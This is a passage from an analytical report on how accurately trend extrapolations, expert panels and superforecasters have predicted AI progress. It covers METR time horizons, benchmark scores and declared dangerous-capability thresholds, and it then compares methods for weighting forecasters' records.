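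The argument for a short window is that companies trained older models differently. Since late 2024, they have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and works especially well on coding and mathematics. Data from 2019 is little help in estimating how fast reinforcement learning improves a model.

But a change in method can also produce a temporary burst of growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but that once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. If this is right, extrapolating the fast rate for several years will overestimate progress.

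The scale might also make growth look uneven. METR assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

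An analyst who fits a trend to data that includes models passing through that easy stretch will get a doubling time that is too short for longer tasks. But this can't explain why the March 2025 forecast was too low, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch and the horizon still grew faster than the seven-month trend.

### Revisions and the ceiling

METR's estimates have also changed for reasons unrelated to new models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so a forecast made at the old rate would have seemed to underestimate progress by more after the revision. The old suite is the fairer comparison for a forecast made with it, and on that suite the March 2025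 trend was still too low by a factor of 1.9.

METR then found a mistake in how it had fitted its success curves. The correction, which METR (2026) discussed in March, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A full 20% cut would put GPT-5 at 171 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 256. The seven-month trend would still have been too low by a factor of about 1.7, so the fitting mistake explains only part of the trend's error.

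The long tasks are the least certain part of the suite. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January version, and it estimated the length of the others. If those estimates are too high, the horizons of the strongest models are too high as well.

By February, METR (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, and it gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March.

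A result like this can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. The three rates in the table above give about 8, 10 and 14 hours by the end of March, so all of them underestimated Mythos Preview. The same measurement couldn't have disproved a forecast of 100 hours. A track record that includes many such results will lean towards underestimates, much like a record of date questions that resolve only when the event happens.

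Most benchmarks eventually have this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. An analyst forecasting five years ahead may have to switch measures partway, and the old measure's curve doesn't show where the new one starts.

### The panel and the trend on the same question

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the best 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. Extrapolating the trend can also produce a forecast for this question. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

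| Source | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3.0 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 207 days | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The two trend forecasts assume that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, for which METR calculated the seven-month figure. METR's success curve shows when this holds. The chance of completing a task of length t is

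p = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^k),

where H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 4^(−1/k).

If k stays the same from one model to the next, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, so both double at the same rate. If newer models become more consistent on short tasks, k rises and the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon. When k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

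The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly matched the old seven-month trend. They may have extrapolated it themselves, or they may have expected the faster growth of the previous year to fade. Using the seven-month trend instead of the panel would have barely changed the forecast, while using the four-month trend would have nearly doubled it.

On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The four-month trend would have reached that level in late August and the seven-month trend in late November. Because the question is about the best result of the year, the answer can't fall below 3.1 hours. The experts' median is only about 10% higher, with almost eight months left, so it will probably be too low. It isn't yet clear whether the 6.4-hour forecast will be too low or too high.

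Starting from 20 April makes both trend forecasts slightly too low, because the model that held the record had come out earlier. Each month between its release and the survey would add 11% to the slower forecast and 19% to the faster one.

The panel departed much further from the trend on the longer-range question of when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The seven-month trend gives September 2027 and the four-month trend gives February 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Even if the experts meant the start of 2030, their answer implies a doubling time of about 18 months from April 2026, while their forecast for the end of 2026 implies about seven months.

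Some slowdown is plausible, for the reasons given above. But expecting one this severe is odd when there is no sign of it in the data, and the same experts had already predicted that AI would reach high scores in mathematics later than it did. For questions several years away, switching from the panel's forecast to even the slower trend would make the predicted date more than two years earlier.

### A published extrapolation of three benchmarks

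The best evidence on extrapolation comes from forecasts published in advance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey.

They first compared six methods by backtesting them on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. A two-step method worked better. It uses a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that ability.

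A single number summarising a model's scores on other benchmarks was the most accurate measure of ability, with a typical error of 8.2 points. Pimpale and colleagues instead used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, because nearly every leading model had one. Those ratings gave a typical error of 9.5 points.

They also made separate forecasts for models with simple and with advanced supporting software, which lets a model run code and edit files. With their simple version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and with the best public version it fixed 62%. A trend that mixes the two setups therefore partly measures how much effort people put into the supporting software.

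The medians from AI Digest's survey, which closed a few weeks earlier, can serve as a comparison. The table uses the forecasts for highly developed software where they exist. Errors are in percentage points, with logits in brackets, except for RE-Bench, where they are on the benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Extrapolation | AI Digest respondents | Result | Error of extrapolation | Error of respondents |
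|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −6.1 (−0.46) | −7.1 (−0.55) |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | +16.0 (+0.85) | +20.0 (+1.03) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.03 |

On the first two benchmarks, the curve's forecasts were nearly the same as the respondents'. The respondents had seen recent scores and probably extrapolated from them. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would have improved accuracy very little, because their errors had the same sign on every benchmark.

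The respondents did far better on RE-Bench, but the comparison is a little unfair. Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's scores, and they warned that 0.73 might be too low because METR hadn't tried hard to get the best out of the models. They had also expected a score of 1, the level of a strong human expert, around December 2026. A model passed it about a year early, still within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. An interval nearly eight years wide is reasonable given thin data from three benchmarks, but it would hardly help anyone decide when to have safeguards ready.

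The forecasts for models in a simple setup, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, remain ungraded. Grading them would require running the models of early 2026 in that same setup, with its limit of 50 messages. The best public scores can't be used instead because they come from much better setups.

Pimpale and colleagues identified the most likely cause of error. Nearly all of their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI had just introduced o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. Some of their backtests also covered only two months, so they had little evidence of how accurate a forecast 11 months ahead would be. Despite the new method, the result on SWE-bench Verified was lower than they expected, so extrapolation can overestimate progress as well as underestimate it.

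### When the rate of progress changes

A forecast that assumes a fixed rate of progress will be too low if progress speeds up. There is some evidence that progress sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

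Suppose an analyst had fitted a straight line to the index in October 2025 and extended it by a year. Anthropic would have reached the level forecast for October 2026 in a little over six months, and by that October the line would have been almost 11 months behind. METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI to develop AI. If so, the rate might keep rising, and even a newly fitted line would soon be too low.

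Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, METR added, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

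An analyst can make the curve accelerate by shortening each successive doubling time. *AI 2027* used such a curve, but in 2025 the 80% horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the published version predicted. The fixed seven-month trend was too slow that year. The two curves therefore bracketed the outcome, which none of the groups of people did on the tournament's AI questions. Averaging the curves would have been more accurate than relying on either one, although one year of one measure is weak evidence for a general rule.

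Refitting the trend on better data will improve the estimate of its rate, and METR has extended its suite of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

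How fast the horizon grows may therefore depend on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Both sets of figures could be right, because research inside a company is messier than METR's tasks and its success is harder to judge. An extrapolation of METR's chart is a forecast of performance on similar tasks, and applying it to other work requires separate evidence.

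## Whether a record on benchmarks carries over to dangerous capabilities

To decide when safeguards must be ready, people need to know when an AI system will cross a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. A source's good record of forecasting benchmark scores may not help them much. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Yet OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach High, the second-highest of its risk levels, in biology, though AI Digest quotes the company as saying that its models were "on the cusp". A source could therefore have forecast o3's test score correctly and still been wrong about whether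 it would cross the threshold.

### From a score to a declared threshold

A benchmark question resolves when somebody publishes a score. Before a question about a dangerous capability threshold can resolve, somebody has to choose a test that would reveal the ability and decide whom to compare the model with. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a paper on reasoning models in science, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than 94% of individual expert virologists. But the institute's forecasters had to predict when a model would match the best of five teams, and nobody could tell whether o3 had done so until a follow-up study measured how well teams score.

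A model can also do well on such a test without being able to help somebody make a virus. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real work, that outsiders know little about the quality of most other tests, and that current tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that make sceptics doubt the danger.

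Thresholds differ between companies. Anthropic has its own levels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), as *AI and Biological Risk* explains, so a forecast about one of those isn't a forecast about OpenAI's High. In cyber security, a threshold's meaning can also shift over time, because people keep finding new weaknesses in software and repairing old ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

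Finally, the developer decides what to declare. Let c be the chance that a model has the ability by the deadline, h the chance that the developer declares the threshold crossed if it does, and a the chance that the developer declares it as a precaution if it doesn't. The chance of a declaration is

ch + (1 − c)a.

If c is 60%, h is 70% and a is 20%, the probability of a declaration is 50%. A source that puts c at 40% and h at 95%, with the same a, also forecasts 50%. It is exactly right about the declaration but underestimates the probability of the ability by 20 points. That source's record would mislead a planner who needs safeguards before the ability exists, whether or not anyone announces it.

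### When biologists expected a model to match virologists

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) report the institute's survey on this subject in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters chosen for strong results in geopolitical tournaments. The participants estimated when language models would gain various abilities, and how much each would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

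The median participant didn't expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then found that o3 already matched that team, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

Preferring one group to the other would not have avoided this error. The institute says both experts and superforecasters expected the risky abilities to take until 2030, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how much those abilities would add to the risk. There were twice as many experts, so the combined median mostly reflects their views and could hide a modest difference between the groups. In the 2022 tournament, the experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but many of those experts specialised in AI. The biologists knew what a virologist can do, but the question also depended on how fast language models improve.

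The result is weaker evidence about the survey's other forecasts. Williams and colleagues asked about 13 capability scenarios. By July 2025, a model had met one of them and probably a second, which was strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and for the remaining scenarios those dates could still prove right, or even too early.

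By the experts' own estimates, it mattered a good deal that they predicted the virology result too late. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the test. An expert who thought that match was years away was therefore planning for a fifth of the risk that their own answers implied. The experts also expected precautions to reduce the risk. If AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

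### A laboratory trial with the opposite error

For the best experiment so far on what novices can do in a laboratory, raising the forecasts would have made them less accurate, even though the virology test might suggest that forecasts about AI and biology are too low.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what share of novices 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists expected to complete all three core tasks. The last two columns give the signed errors of the forecasts for the group with language models.

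| Source (median) | Internet only | With language models | Signed error (points) | Signed error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | −11 | −1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | −22 | −1.9 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | −35 | −2.5 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The actual percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other. Even with such small numbers, the 95% confidence interval for four successes out of 77 is only about 1% to 13%, so bad luck among the novices probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' error, let alone the virologists'.

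Superforecasters look like the better source here, the reverse of the result on the tournament's AI questions. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the groups kept the same order in only a little over 75% of random resamples. The ranking also depends on what is being forecast. The virologists were furthest off mainly because they overestimated novices, with or without AI. Their median forecasts for the two conditions imply that language models would raise the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of about 2.2. Since the models produced no detectable benefit, the virologists were arguably closer on the effect of AI.

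Both biological results can be right, because models had learned to answer hard questions about experiments, while novices still had to carry the experiments out. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. After seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Running those trials would show whether the forecasters have now corrected too far.

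### The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The forecasts of 2025 benchmark results in AI Digest's survey were fairly accurate. AI Digest also asked respondents whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels by the end of that year. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the outcomes.

| Risk area | Change in level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
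| Cyber security | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Not scored, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Three rises out of three are only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, even though the probabilities averaged 52%. If the probabilities were exactly right and the events independent, all three rises would still happen about 12% of the time. The events probably weren't independent, because one company assessed the same few models in every area, and strong dependence could raise that chance to as much as 30%. Any event that happens also gives a positive signed error, however good the forecast, and the scored questions include none where the level stayed the same, which would have given a negative error to offset the three positive ones.

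Only the forecast on the biological question was on the wrong side of 50%, and that question's outcome is doubtful. OpenAI replaced its rules in April 2025, and AI Digest then expected to mark the question ambiguous. Epoch AI reports that it resolved yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old wording. Copies of the same questions on Metaculus show how much such decisions matter. There, *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* resolved yes, but *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* was still unresolved in July 2026, with a forecast of 10%. Leaving out the biological question would raise the chance of the remaining two outcomes to 39%, which is not evidence of bias.

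The respondents' reasons are more informative than the score. Under the old definition, a model counted as High if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they gave too little weight to the second, easier route. Some also expected OpenAI to under-report risks.

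Wording affected market traders too. The Manifold market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions from December 2023. In July 2025, its prices implied a combined 24% chance that one of the two biological and chemical thresholds would be reached first. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk that month, but it did so under its new rules, so the rating doesn't necessarily settle the market.

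An individual forecaster's accuracy also varies between kinds of question. In one survey, Cotra's benchmark forecasts were mostly too high and her revenue forecast was far too low, but she judged that she had done fine on OpenAI's risk levels.

### Forecasts of the 2026 cyber thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High, in a forthcoming model. On 1 September it said that model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the Critical level. The AI Digest survey can't be scored against this because it covered only a rise from Low to Medium.

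Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025), a question that opened in July 2025, can be scored. That October, its forecast was 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and reached Critical about seven months later, compared with the forecast gap of a year. The forecasts were therefore about two months too late for High and eight months too late for Critical.

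Only one person had made that forecast, so it is almost no evidence about Metaculus. The first error is also uncertain, because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, while the question is when the company will report that a system has achieved that level. A strict judge might wait for a later model, which would make the forecast for High look better without any change in what AI systems could do.

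OpenAI's own warnings were more useful for forecasting a few months ahead. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, an increase of 2.1 logits. OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June, a month before it rated ChatGPT Agent High.

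Both warnings came true quickly, but neither gave a probability, and a claim that a model could reach a level can hardly be wrong. OpenAI also decides the outcome it is forecasting. It knows its unreleased models and its own standards better than anyone else, so it is a good source on what it will declare next, but not necessarily on when a model will first have the ability or what will happen in several years.

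### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose judgement to trust about threats over the rest of the century, but it didn't.

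So nobody can settle a dispute about catastrophe in 2100 by pointing out that one side forecast 2024 better. But the institute could only compare people's accuracy on the early questions with their beliefs about long-run risks, not with their accuracy about those risks, because the long-run outcomes are still unknown. People who did well on the early questions may still prove to be better judges of distant risks, even though they disagree with one another about them. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030.

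Measurement error could also hide a real relationship. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √R, where R is the share of the variation in measured accuracy that comes from lasting skill. If R is 10%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants. The 38 questions also didn't specifically test skill at forecasting AI.

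Parry and colleagues found something similar in biology. The 15 people who most accurately forecast the laboratory trial gave a median 0.18% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. The gap is small given that the middle half of all responses ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* is one example of carrying a record over. It prefers the superforecasters' lower estimates of biological catastrophe to the experts', partly because of evidence, which it calls scant, that generalists forecast better than specialists. Some of that evidence comes from forecasts of what development programmes would achieve, which the paper concedes are very different from forecasts of biological catastrophes over the next century. The tournament's results have since weakened this argument, because the two groups were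 about equally accurate, but the laboratory trial slightly supports it.

Benchmark records are still worth considering when a threshold may be a year or two away, because a question about what a model will do next year has more in common with a benchmark question than with one about human extinction.

### What to check before carrying a record over

The most useful check is whether a score, an experiment with people, or a company's announcement will settle the new question. If the source's past questions were settled in a different way, its error on the new one may even run in the opposite direction from its past average. The biological forecasts placed a test result years later than it happened but greatly overestimated how novices would perform in a laboratory, though the same institute collected both from similar kinds of people.

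To judge forecasts about a declared threshold, a reader needs to know the exact definition the forecasters used, whether a precautionary declaration counts, and what happens if the company rewrites its rules. The reader also needs to know whether the record includes thresholds that models had not crossed by the deadline. How far ahead the source was forecasting matters too, because a developer's warning a month before a release is weak evidence of how well it forecasts three years ahead.

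Correcting a forecast date also requires converting the source's error in score into an error in time, which depends on how fast scores rise. Suppose a source's forecasts run 0.5 logits too low on a test, and a capability threshold corresponds to a fixed score on that test. The source's date for reaching the threshold will be about three months late if scores rise by 2 logits a year, and a year late if they rise by 0.5 logits a year.

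If no past question resembles the new one closely enough, the reader doesn't know which way the source is likely to err. Widening the forecast's range in both directions is then safer than moving its median, and it is also safer to prepare for the early end of that range.

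## Selecting and weighting the sources

Someone with several sources can follow the one with the best record, average the few best, or keep them all and weight each by its record. All three are ways of setting weights. Following one source gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0, while averaging the best three gives each of them a weight of one third.

### How much bias reweighting can remove

Let bᵢ be the bias of source i, positive if the source underestimates progress. Let wᵢ be its weight, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to 1. The pool's signed error on any question is the weighted average of the sources' signed errors, so over many questions the pool's bias is

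B = Σ wᵢbᵢ.

A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Therefore

min bᵢ ≤ B ≤ max bᵢ.

A pool can reach zero only if at least one source has a bias of zero or below.

Sources that all underestimate on average can still bracket the outcome on some questions, because noise sometimes pushes one of their forecasts above it. Averaging helps on those questions, but it doesn't remove the bias the sources share.

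When all the sources are biased in the same direction, negative weights can cancel the bias but positive weights can't. With biases of +5 and +15, a weight of 1.5 on the first source and −0.5 on the second gives a bias of zero. This is still a form of correction, because it moves the first source's forecast further from the second's by half the gap between them. It also increases noise. If the two sources are equally noisy and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance is 2.5 times that of one source alone.

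Few sources forecast AI benchmark results too high. The clearest overestimates came from *AI 2027*, company leaders and, on one benchmark of five, AI Digest's respondents. A reader who excludes all such sources as too extreme will probably be left with forecasts that are all too low, and no weighted average of those can correct the bias.

### Bias and noise together

Weights that reduce bias can increase noise, so we need a measure that includes both. The pool's expected squared error is

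(Σ wᵢbᵢ)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of source i's errors around their average and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of sources i and j (it equals 1 when i and j are the same source). The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the weighted noise. If every source has the same σ and every pair the same ρ, the second term becomes

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢ²).

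With n sources, equal weights minimize Σ wᵢ², at 1/n. The variance stays above ρσ² however many sources are in the pool, because averaging can't cancel errors the sources share.

Suppose four sources forecast benchmark scores. W, X and Y forecast too low on average, with biases of +14, +10 and +6 percentage points, while Z forecasts too high, with a bias of −8. Each source's noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the noise in any two sources has a correlation of 0.3. The typical error in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

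| Choice | Weights on W, X, Y and Z | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | +6.0 | 16.2 |
| Equal weights | 25% each | +5.5 | 11.7 |
| X, Y and Z equally | 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% | +2.7 | 11.3 |
| Weights that cancel the bias | 8%, 16%, 24%, 52% | 0 | 11.1 |

Y is the most accurate single source, but the plain average is much more accurate. The weights in the last row have the least noise of the many sets that would bring the bias to zero. They improve on equal weights by only 0.6 points because most of the error is noise. The gain is worth more than 0.6 points to a planner because a bias of +5.5 makes safeguards late on average, while noise makes them late on some occasions and early on others.

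### Following the source with the best record

Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of the roughly 50 economists on the Wall Street Journal's panel in the second half of 2005. Over the following six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*).

Sohn may not have become worse at forecasting. A record reflects both skill and luck, and the source that ranks first has usually had good luck, which won't carry over. Suppose five sources each have a true bias of +8 points, noise with a standard deviation of 12 points, and independent errors. After six questions, the standard error of each measured bias is 4.9 points. On average, the lowest of the five measurements falls 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the best-ranked source will seem to have a bias of only +2.3 points. On the next six questions,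 its expected bias is +8 points.

When sources do differ, part of the apparent lead lasts. If R is the share of the variation in measured records that comes from lasting differences, then

expected bias = average bias + R × (measured bias − average bias).

When R is 50%, a source with a measured bias of +2.3, in a group that averages +8, has an expected bias of about +5. It is still preferable, but a reader who took +2.3 at face value would think that choosing it removed most of the bias.

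Long records make R larger. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* studied fantasy soccer, in which millions of people repeatedly pick teams of real players, and found that many participants would do better by imitating someone who had done well in the past. AI forecasting has far fewer repeated predictions.

### Averaging a few good sources

Mannes and colleagues propose a compromise between using only the best source and averaging the whole crowd. The analyst ranks the forecasters by past accuracy, takes the top few (typically three to six) and averages their forecasts with equal weights. This leaves out the weakest forecasters if the ranking is informative, and still gives much of the benefit of averaging if the ranking mostly reflects luck.

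They tested the idea on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each method's error as a fraction of the average individual's error. The figures for small crowds are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
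|---|---|---|
| Best forecaster in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best forecaster over all past rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked on all past rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best forecaster in both datasets. They beat the average of everyone by less, and in the laboratory data a small crowd ranked on only one round did not beat it.

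The published version of the research supports the same conclusion. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an analysis of the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional economists that ranked them by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the top ten was more accurate than that of the whole crowd, and adding more forecasters to the ten made the average worse. Five quarters can be enough because the analyst only needs to tell the better forecasters from the worse ones, not measure each forecaster's error precisely.

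Jack Soll, one of the researchers, says the method is meant for choosing among 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. A reader comparing experts, superforecasters, Metaculus and a fitted trend has only four sources. The method is better suited to choosing forecasters from a large group, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, once an analyst can rank its members by how they did on earlier AI questions.

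Soll's other condition is that the forecasters disagree. In his class, students guess the value of the nickels that would fill a water bottle, which is $69. A single student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30, because some students guess too high and others too low. Averaging may help much less with four AI forecasters who read the same papers and start from the same chart.

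### Weighting sources by what they add

A forecaster with a mediocre record can still be valuable if the others tend to be wrong in the opposite direction. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much each person improves the crowd. For every past question they score the crowd's average forecast, remove one forecaster, and score the average again. The forecaster's contribution is the mean difference,

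Cⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁻ʲ),

where Nⱼ is the number of questions that forecaster j answered, Sᵢ is the crowd's score on question i (higher is better) and Sᵢ⁻ʲ is its score without forecaster j. The method drops everyone whose contribution isn't positive and weights the others in proportion to their contributions.

Budescu and Chen tried this on 104 yes/no questions about current events, using the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 75, equal weights scored 83.7 and contribution weights 88.3, which closes 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Weighting the same people by their own past scores gave only 77.4, worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen attribute this to forecasters' tendency to do well or badly on the same questions, which makes a person's own score a poor guide to whether they know more than the rest.

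The weights for each of those questions came from all the other questions, including later ones. A stricter test on 90 new questions used only results already known at the time, and contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of them. But contribution weights did worse on the 16 economic questions in that set. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later argued for the method using data from a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

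For a pool that underestimates AI progress, this method will favour sources like Z in the invented example. Z's own typical error is 17.0 points, larger than Y's, but removing Z from the equally weighted pool would raise the pool's typical error from 11.7 to 14.8, while removing Y would raise it only to 12.2. Removing W or X would improve the pool slightly, so the method gives them no weight.

With only four sources, however, this method produces weights that are too extreme. Weighting the sources in proportion to those contributions, measured in squared error, would put 88% on Z and 12% on Y. The pool would then overestimate by 6.3 points and have a typical error of 15.2, considerably worse than with equal weights. Averaging Y and Z equally gives a typical error of 12.1.

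Budescu and Chen found a similar limit with the European Central Bank's survey of economists. For inflation, the top six contributors with equal weights did best, scoring 62.6 points against 57.9 for the average of everyone. Budescu and Chen found that number by trying every group size on the same data, so six may not be best elsewhere. Equal weights beat contribution weights in groups of fewer than 16, but in groups of fewer than three, both did worse than the average of everyone. For economic growth, neither the crowd nor the weighted pool beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly, and no weighting method can supply knowledge that the forecasters lack.

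### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model sets weights by testing forecasters on questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, and the experts don't know them. In a common version, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every answer. Those three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these expected shares, pₖ, with the actual shares, sₖ, by calculating

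2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of test questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly.

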